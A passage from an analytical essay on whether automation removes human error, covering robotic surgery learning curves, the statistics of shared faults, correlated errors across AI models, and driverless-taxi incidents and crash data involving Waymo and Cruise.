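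*Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* found that 87% of the surgeons in the American gallbladder data had performed fewer than ten of these operations with the robot between 2010 and 2019. The patients averaged over 70 years old, so the study probably missed operations on younger people, but few of these surgeons can have been close to expert. Bile duct injuries became less common with experience, and the study estimates that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the laparoscopic injury rate.

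That seems a lot for a routine operation, but laparoscopic surgeons set a very high standard, with about one severe injury in 500 patients. The estimate is rough because few surgeons had done enough operations to test it.

If a surgeon's extra risk started at half a percentage point and fell steadily to zero over those 300 to 450 operations, it would average a quarter of a point. That is about one additional bile duct injury for every surgeon who reaches the injury rate of laparoscopy. A hospital might accept that if robotic surgery then became safer than laparoscopy, but no study has shown that it does. A surgeon who stops after ten operations exposes patients to the highest extra risk with almost no benefit in return.

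Using the robot for gallbladder removal may benefit other patients. Kalata and colleagues suggest that some surgeons practise with the robot on this operation because they know it so well. The skills they gain might later help someone with rectal cancer, for whom the robot has an advantage. But the gallbladder patient takes the risk for someone else's benefit, and should at least know that. Surgeons could get some of the same practice more safely on a simulator or with a second surgeon who has experience of the robot.

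Bile duct injuries during robotic gallbladder removal were less common at busy hospitals, but still more common than with laparoscopy. At the quarter of hospitals that performed the most robotic gallbladder removals, the injury rate was 0.6% with the robot and 0.2% with laparoscopy. At the quarter that performed the fewest, the rates were 1.1% and 0.2%, though the 1.1% figure is very uncertain. High volume at a hospital does not mean that its surgeons are experienced, since a busy department may divide its robotic cases among many beginners.

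Critics also objected that laparoscopic surgery caused more bile duct injuries when it replaced open gallbladder removal about 30 years ago. Surgeons gained experience, professional societies taught safer techniques, and the injury rate in the Medicare data was down to 0.3% by 2010 and 0.1% by 2019. Robotic surgery may be at an earlier stage of the same improvement, since its rate also fell, from 0.7% in 2013 to about 0.45% in 2019. But laparoscopy was improving at the same time, and the robotic rate in 2019 was still about three times as high.

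## How can average harm fall while the risk of mass harm rises?

Trials and insurance claims give an average rate of harm, such as two bile duct injuries per 1,000 operations. The average is the same whether those injuries come one at a time from separate slips or all in one month from a single software fault. But a fault in every copy of a machine can injure thousands of people before anyone stops it.

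Manual practice has common-cause failures too. Surgeons in many countries had adopted minimally invasive surgery for early cervical cancer before the LACC trial linked it to more deaths. Failures are more closely correlated across machines, because every copy can receive the same fault on the same day.

### How linked errors add up

Suppose surgeons perform *n* procedures, each with the same chance *p* of an error. The expected number of errors is *np*, whether or not the errors are linked. Linkage changes how much the total varies around *np* from year to year.

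Count each procedure as 1 if it goes wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of a single count is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of these variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of procedures. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, and if each has correlation *ρ*, its covariance is *ρp*(1 − *p*). Adding everything together gives

variance of the total = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

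With 100,000 procedures a year and an error rate of 1%, the expected total is 1,000 errors a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 31, so nearly every year will have between 900 and 1,100 errors. If the correlation *ρ* between errors in any two procedures is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 316, and totals of 700 or 1,300 would be ordinary.

If the correlation between failures is 0.001, knowing that one operation went wrong raises the chance that another given operation also did from 1% to about 1.1%. No hospital would notice a correlation that small. It matters only because 100,000 operations form about five billion pairs.

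When errors are correlated, performing more operations hardly makes the total proportionally easier to predict. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 3% of the expected total for a national health service that performs 100,000 operations a year, and 1% for one that performs a million. With *ρ* at 0.001, it stays near 31% however many operations there are.

The formula gives the size of the variation but not how it is spread over the years. The same correlation could come from a staff shortage that makes some years slightly worse than others, or from one catastrophe in a century.

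### A safer machine with a rare fault

Suppose manual practice harms 1,000 of 100,000 patients a year. Automation harms 400, but each year there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that harms another 20,000. The fault adds an average of 200 patients a year, so the expected total with automation is 600, compared with 1,000 by hand.

But hardly any year would look like the average. In 99 years out of 100 the total would be close to 400, and in the other it would be about 20,400. The chance of going ten years without the fault is about 90% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). A hospital system could easily use the machine for a decade and conclude that it had cut harm by 60%, when the true reduction was 40%.

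The chance of the fault could also be well above 1% without anyone knowing.

| Yearly chance of the shared fault | Expected patients harmed a year | Chance of ten years without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 420 | 99% |
| 1% | 600 | 90% |
| 3% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 10% | 2,400 | 35% |

If the yearly chance of a fault is 3%, automation is no better than manual practice, yet about three in four decades would pass without a fault and look like a great success. If fault-free years were the only evidence, it would take about 300 of them to be 95% sure that the yearly chance was below 1%. Adding hospitals might expose the software to more unusual conditions, but it would not help much, because they would all be running the same software and a million operations in a fault-free year would still count as one year of evidence.

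A health service minimising expected injuries would choose the machine if the yearly chance of mass harm was below 3%. One reason to be more cautious is that hospitals can treat 1,000 injured patients over a year, but 20,000 extra would overwhelm them and some patients would probably die waiting. Another is that hospitals can measure the rates of 400 and 1,000 injuries a year, whereas the 1% chance is largely a guess.

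### Why the speed of detection matters

The figure of 20,000 is for a fault that goes unnoticed for a whole year and harms one patient in five. If someone stops the machines after 500 operations with the fault active, the fault will harm about 100 patients, and the expected total will fall from 600 to 401 a year.

But at 100,000 operations a year, hospitals perform 500 in less than two days. After a month, the fault would have harmed more than 1,600 people. If 250 hospitals shared the work, each would have performed about two of the first 500 operations, and most would have had no injured patient. Only someone who pooled reports from all of them within hours would see a pattern. Existing databases fall far short of this. Even the 11 reports of a missing notch warning that Rowe and Rowe found were scattered across four categories.

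Surgeons also discover some harm too late to spare other patients. A perforated bowel causes symptoms within days, but a cancer that a machine failed to remove completely may take years to return. By then, surgeons could have treated everyone the same way.

Stopping also causes harm, because patients still need their operations. Suppose investigators take three months to find and correct the fault, and surgeons perform 25,000 operations by hand in the meantime. At the old manual rate, they would harm 250 patients, compared with 100 for a sound machine. If surgeons were out of practice and their error rate had risen to 3%, they would harm 750, more than the fault had harmed before the stop. Stopping would still be right, since the faulty machine would harm about 5,000 in those three months. But stopping for a false alarm would cause hundreds of injuries without preventing any, so a system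 that stops quickly also needs a quick way to find out whether the alarm was justified.

### San Francisco's power cut

Shared faults of this kind do happen. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis there. In a filing to the state's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

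Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases the car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

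Such a queue can form suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, almost nobody waits. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another five minutes. Those cars also block the street for the ones behind. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

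Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. It resolved over 96% of them without sending anyone to the car, and says some had ordinary causes such as traffic. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably confuses stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which fits Waymo's figures. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

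Waymo's hotline for first responders, the backup for a stalled car, failed for the same reason. It might have been adequate for one stalled car at a time, but the power cut stalled many at once. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo does not deserve all the blame for the evening's gridlock. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) argues that the power cut was the main cause and reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. The cars could also add to the gridlock without any software malfunction. The company had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when the fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. Those successes were poor evidence that it would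 work in a large one, because the weak point was the number of cars that needed help at once.

A fault can also start inside the system. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters reported the next day that police called it a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, some of them on elevated roads. The police said the doors could be opened, but getting out on an elevated road can be dangerous.

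A fleet of self-driving cars could crash less often than human drivers and still fail in this way. When the traffic lights in San Francisco lost power, the self-driving cars had to wait for the same call centre, which human drivers did not need.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The evidence so far suggests that using AI systems from different companies would protect hospitals from shared faults less than they might expect.

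*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Competition to build the best model may therefore make the leading models more similar.

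AI systems also tended to fail on the same cases in a medical test. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 difficult cases, mostly orthopaedic, to seven AI systems. All seven failed 11 of the cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about six such cases. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The cases were few, and doctors had picked them because they expected AI to get them wrong, so the results don't show how often these systems fail in ordinary practice.

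Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, combined four different pretrained image models to outline organs and diseased tissue on medical images. They estimated the equivalent number of independent models as *M*/[1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*], where *M* is the number of models combined and *ρ* is the average correlation between their failures. The bracketed term also appears in the variance formula. The four models were equivalent, on average, to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task.

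Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often. Some of the gap between the majority and the best model reflects the weaker models on the panel.

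For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong in 3.7%. Cutting the correlation to 0.2 would reduce this to 2.8%, while halving one model's error rate instead would reduce it to about 2.5%.

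Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 models judging whether simple claims were true, reading the judgements from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models accepted a false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of cases) as in same-family pairs (9.8%), and another way of reading the judgements gave a slight difference in the other direction. A hospital choosing a second AI system to check the first should probably give more weight to the second system's accuracy than to who made it.

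Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this similarity is real. Two models with nothing in common would still both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues found that models from one company seemed unrelated when analysed alone but visibly similar once other companies' models were added.

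The dispute matters to a hospital because a differently trained model might catch errors caused by shared training data, but not those caused by scans that are hard to read.

These studies also measure something different from the *ρ* in the variance formula. They measure whether two models fail on the same case, whereas a disaster requires many cases to fail together. Hard scans arrive at a fairly steady rate, so two similar models might miss the same few tumours every month without causing a mass event. The danger comes when something makes thousands of cases hard at once, such as a new type of scanner that none of the models was trained on. Similar models would then probably fail together in every hospital, whichever company had supplied them.

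### One repair for every copy

Shared design also lets engineers correct every copy together, faster than anyone could retrain a city's human drivers. Waymo's filing, dated six weeks after the power cut, lists two changes. Staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals spike, and they can mark a whole region as without power. Chinmay Jain, a director at Waymo, later said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at each dark light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

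This advantage grows with time. If half of the 400 yearly injuries in the invented example came from one flaw, a single correction could cut the total to 200. The advantage could outweigh a small risk of mass harm if the company finds faults early and repairs them well.

The same channel can also spread a bad repair. Waymo's new instruction removes a human check from every dark intersection in the marked area, so any flaw in it would affect all the cars there. A repair also covers only the problem engineers had in mind. KQED reported that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks.

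When no repair is ready, a company or regulator can at least stop every copy. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm in November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after some had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Passengers could take another taxi or a slower road, but patients might have no alternative if every hospital in a region relied on the same machine.

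### Varied suppliers and staged updates

Splitting the work between suppliers limits the size of a disaster but doesn't reduce the expected harm. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of the machines, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a fault that harms one in five of its patients. A single fault would then harm 5,000 patients instead of 20,000, but the chance of at least one fault in a given year would rise to about 4%, so the expected total would still be 600. The main gain is that three-quarters of the machines would keep working while engineers repaired the rest. Comparing results with hospitals that use a different machine could also expose the fault sooner.

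None of this works if the four machines share a component, such as one AI model or one company's cloud service. Hospitals may also end up with a single supplier without anyone planning it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared algorithm can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off overall. A hospital that buys the most accurate machine has no reason to consider that every other hospital has bought it too.

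Using several kinds of machine has drawbacks every year, while the disaster it guards against may never happen. If the second-best machine harms 500 patients per 100,000 instead of 400, using it for half of all operations would harm 50 more people a year. Surgeons who move between machines also have more to learn. Rowe and Rowe note that experience with one robot makes the next easier to learn, but the robots in their study failed in such different ways that a surgeon could not assume the same warning signs would apply. Each supplier would also have data from fewer operations, making rare faults harder to detect.

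Staged updates probably offer a better trade-off. Suppose a faulty update goes first to 1% of the machines for two weeks. They would perform about 38 operations and harm about eight patients, when fewer than one would be expected. The company could withdraw the update before it reached anyone else. But if a good update prevented 100 injuries a year, delaying it by two weeks for most patients would allow about four injuries. An urgent safety repair might justify skipping the trial stage.

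A short trial would miss subtler faults. A fault that harmed one extra patient in every 500 would have a 7% chance of harming anyone in those 38 operations, but would harm 200 people a year once every hospital had it. A staged rollout would not have prevented the San Francisco stall either, since the confirmation step had long been in use and caused trouble only when a large power cut affected a large fleet. Waymo could have found that weakness by simulating a surge in requests.

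Frequent updates also make it harder to know whether people and software still catch each other's mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals check this by comparing clinicians' errors with an AI model's on the same cases, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. It concedes that the check will be hardest where the supplier updates the model often. A hospital that receives a new version every month may not finish collecting cases for one version before the next arrives.

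## Did removing the driver remove human error from driving?

Surgical robots and medical AI nearly always leave a person in charge, so their record can't show what happens to errors without one. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and US companies must report the taxis' crashes to the government. That makes driving the best-measured case in which software has replaced the operator. Supporters often argue that removing the driver should prevent most crashes, because human error causes 94% of them.

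### Where the 94% comes from

The 94% figure comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007, its researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. They normally chose one "critical reason" for each crash. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), they assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and the reason was unknown in the remaining 2%.

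A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, and it is often the last failure in a chain. Suppose a city builds a wide, straight road past a school, and a driver speeds on it and hits another car. The critical reason is the driver's speed, and the road's design isn't counted. Researchers chose road design as the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes.

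The fact sheet warns that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as a finding of fault. It also says that researchers only looked the vehicles over from the outside. They mostly found visible problems such as bad tyres, so the 2% for vehicles may be too low.

Many people have ignored the warning. In the records of Maine's legislature, a copy of the fact sheet accompanies a resident's testimony that drivers *cause* 94% of accidents and mechanical failures only 2%. The resident was supporting a bill on vehicle safety inspections, a subject on which the survey is especially weak. Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network, which campaigns against road deaths, argued in Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the claim keeps communities from adopting life-saving policies and street designs.

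The 94% figure is also useless for measuring what driverless cars achieve. If every car were driverless and the number of crashes stayed the same, the driver's share would still fall to zero, because there would be no drivers to assign a critical reason to.

### How much better senses would help

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reread the same survey's files on more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the drivers' errors into five kinds: perceiving, predicting, planning, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation through drink, drugs, illness or sleep. The researchers then imagined that every car on the road was self-driving, had perfect perception and was never incapacitated, but otherwise took the same risks as people do.

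IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that self-driving cars would prevent about a third of crashes, made up of the 23% caused by perception errors alone and the 10% caused by incapacitation. Most of the rest involved mistakes that better perception would not necessarily correct. Planning errors, such as speeding or an illegal manoeuvre, contributed to about 40% of all the crashes.

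IIHS did not present the one-third as a limit on what driverless cars can do, though some people have taken it that way. A designer can also make the car keep to the speed limit and leave more room, even if passengers would rather arrive sooner. The designer can make that choice once for the whole fleet, whereas a human driver makes it on every trip, sometimes when late or angry.

### What happened to the crashes

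Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

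Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 183. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 and three. Because there were so few of these crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a very large improvement.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
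|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Every type of crash in the table became less common, but by very different amounts, so the mix of crash types changed too. Intersection crashes would make up about 39% of the human total but were only 8% of Waymo's. The share of front-to-rear crashes rose from about 17% to 48%.

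In most of those front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covered driverless cars from all companies and found that, in the more serious front-to-rear crashes, they struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Abrupt braking by the driverless car could cause some of these collisions, though Jang found no sign of this.

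### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo built the benchmark itself from police reports of crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo didn't correct the serious-injury and airbag figures this way, so they probably understate its advantage slightly.

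Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading the companies' crash reports and judging which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. These judgements are subjective, but two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and the result is close to Waymo's own.

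Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about the same, although Waymo had driven very little there. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for which streets Waymo used within each urban area. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts, so the San Francisco figure may understate the improvement.

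Empty cars are a bigger complication. A human driver is always there to get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash injures someone. As a rough correction from Teoh and colleagues' figures, if the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, injury crashes would rise by about 40%, and the 82% reduction in Waymo's newer data would shrink to about 75%. It would shrink to about 64% if the correction for unreported crashes were also left out. But crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars can't be the main explanation.

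Comparing Waymo with the average driver means comparing it partly with people who are drunk, sleepy or on the phone. That is the right comparison for predicting what will happen if Waymo replaces ordinary traffic, but a sober professional would be harder to beat. Miller (2026) rejects a claim, made in a report by the group Impact NYC, that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire cars. On Waymo's figures, the claim could be true only if the for-hire drivers had fewer than one serious crash in about 90 million miles.

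Nobody can yet say much about deaths alone. Philip Koopman, who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs about a billion miles before anyone can. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo does not count fatal crashes separately, but it has had only about three serious crashes in total, so at most about three were fatal. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

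According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo says its cars are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. The serious-injury figure supports this, but injury crashes overall fell by a factor of five to six. These figures don't cover freeways or snowy cities, and they apply only to Waymo because its competitors do not publish the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction is still too large, and appears in too many independent measures, to be explained by the choice of benchmark. It is also much larger than the one-third reduction IIHS expected from better senses alone, though that estimate covered different crashes.

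### Cruise, October 2023

Crash rates don't show how a particular failure happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet and reaching more than seven miles an hour.

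Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, which is usually sensible because a car stopped in a lane is a hazard. One camera showed part of the woman's legs, but the software did not track them. Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

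A human driver might also have hit the woman, since she landed in front of the car with almost no warning. Human drivers also sometimes drag pedestrians, but a careful driver who has stopped after hitting someone does not normally start driving again to find a better place to park.

That manoeuvre resulted from decisions by several people, none of whom was in the street when the crash happened. Engineers had decided that the car should move after certain collisions, and that it could do so without first confirming that nobody was underneath. A simulation would have exposed the fault only if somebody had thought to include a person trapped beneath the car. Managers had decided that the cars were ready to carry passengers through a busy city at night.

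Cruise then made the damage much worse by not fully disclosing what had happened. When staff met city, state and federal officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. The staff played a video but did not describe the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of a plan to mislead regulators, but criticised the company's poor leadership and its "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

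California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. The software had caused the dragging, but the people who wrote Cruise's report left it out. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month later.

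### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses but then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains why. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and it had caused no known trouble of this kind. Then an update dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and would move on to let it through. Impatient human drivers also pass school buses, but hardly any do so to get out of the bus's way.

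The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board considered the problem and figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, then decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

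Eight weeks is fast compared with the surgical recalls, but managers also had to decide what the cars should do in the meantime. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped and whether it would file a recall. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request, and points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

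The correction did not end the problem. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children, and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators, adds that five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

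This was an ordinary operator error, made more than a thousand miles from the car. It also depended on a design decision by Waymo's engineers, who had let a single wrong answer set the car moving again. They could have required a second opinion before a car passed anything that looked like a school bus, though this would have caused some delays. The same trade-off between waiting and moving contributed to the San Francisco stall described earlier.

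In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Later changes may therefore have worked better than the first one, although a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records the car and reports it.

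Waymo's cars have also mishandled situations that don't involve school buses. NHTSA recall notices from 2026 describe software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, or enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Most human drivers understand a row of cones or a police officer's raised hand without special training, so an average crash rate may be a poor guide to where a driverless car will need help.

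### Whose error was it?

*Human Error* (1990), by the psychologist James Reason, offers one way to trace these failures to people. It separates the slips and mistakes of people at the controls, whose effects appear almost at once, from hidden weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system. Such a weakness can have no effect for years until something else triggers it. On this view, an organisation that only retrains or replaces the operator leaves the weakness in place for the next operator.

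Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of buses closely fits the description. It was harmless until the August update changed the predictions it relied on. But the accidents Reason described usually also required a slip by an operator, and in autumn 2025 there was no operator. The failure came from the combination of two pieces of software that were each reasonable alone, so an engineer testing either one separately could easily have missed it.

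A drawback of Reason's approach is that investigators can always find a hidden weakness if they look far enough back, because every organisation has some. Reason later worried that investigators were searching too widely for causes. To show that a weakness mattered, they need evidence that the accident would have been less likely without it. Waymo's account provides this evidence for the bus feature, since the behaviour appeared only after the update and the company could point to the conflict between the two pieces of code. There is much less evidence that management pressure, for example, contributed.

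In *Behind Human Error* (2010), David Woods, Sidney Dekker and colleagues question the term "human error" itself. They argue that people apply it once they know how things turned out, when the right choice looks obvious and the person's actual choice looks careless. An investigation that finds "human error" should therefore go on to ask why the action made sense at the time.

The 94% figure illustrates this objection. The researchers knew there had been a crash, looked for the last thing to go wrong, and usually attributed it to the driver. The remote assistant's "No" could be judged the same way. It was plainly the wrong answer, but the preliminary report does not cover what the assistant could see, how long there was to decide, or how many other cars were waiting. Those details matter because a blurred picture would call for a better camera or a different question, while a habit of answering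 too quickly would call for training or fewer requests per person.

Woods and Dekker's argument also applies to engineers. Someone who blames a programmer for failing to foresee how two features would interact is using hindsight, just as people do when they blame drivers. Blaming the programmer instead of the driver doesn't in itself explain anything. But the argument doesn't excuse Cruise's false report, which was wrong when the company filed it, whatever happened next.

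In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system with a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, that person takes the blame and protects the system's reputation, even if they had little control over the system. One of Elish's examples is the Air France 447 crash described earlier.

The clearest case on the road is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car had a safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to IIHS, the software struggled to identify Herzberg, failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and failed to take the right action to avoid her. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found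 that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to stop its drivers' attention from drifting, a problem that Bainbridge had described 35 years before the crash.

Cruise's car had nobody in it, and the blame fell on the company's leaders. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff a month later. This suggests that removing the driver can make it easier to hold a company responsible, because there is no driver to blame first. Surgeons still take the blame first in operating rooms, as the malpractice suits show. Remote assistants may come to take it first on the roads, though so far the questions about them have also gone to the companies. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

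### Can the claim ever be true?

One objection to tracing every failure back to a designer or manager is that people make all machines, so if every design fault counts as human error, no machine could ever remove it. The claim that AI removes human error would then be false even if driverless cars never injured anyone again.

This objection is correct, because a definition that settles the question in advance can't help anyone decide whether to get into the car. The opposite definition has the same problem. If only drivers can make human errors, removing the driver removes human error by definition, however often the car crashes.

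Answering this question requires specifying whose error is meant and measuring harm separately. Operator error is a mistake by the person carrying out the task, and evidence can show whether it has become rarer. Waymo has removed nearly all of it from its own cars. No driver can fall asleep or look at a phone, and the remaining operator errors come from remote assistants and other staff who help the cars. Whether the errors of designers and managers now do more harm than the drivers' errors did can be checked against injury counts, which include crashes of every cause, whether an engineer, an assistant or another driver was at fault. Waymo's cars still had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. On the roads where Waymo has published results, replacing the driver has clearly been worthwhile.

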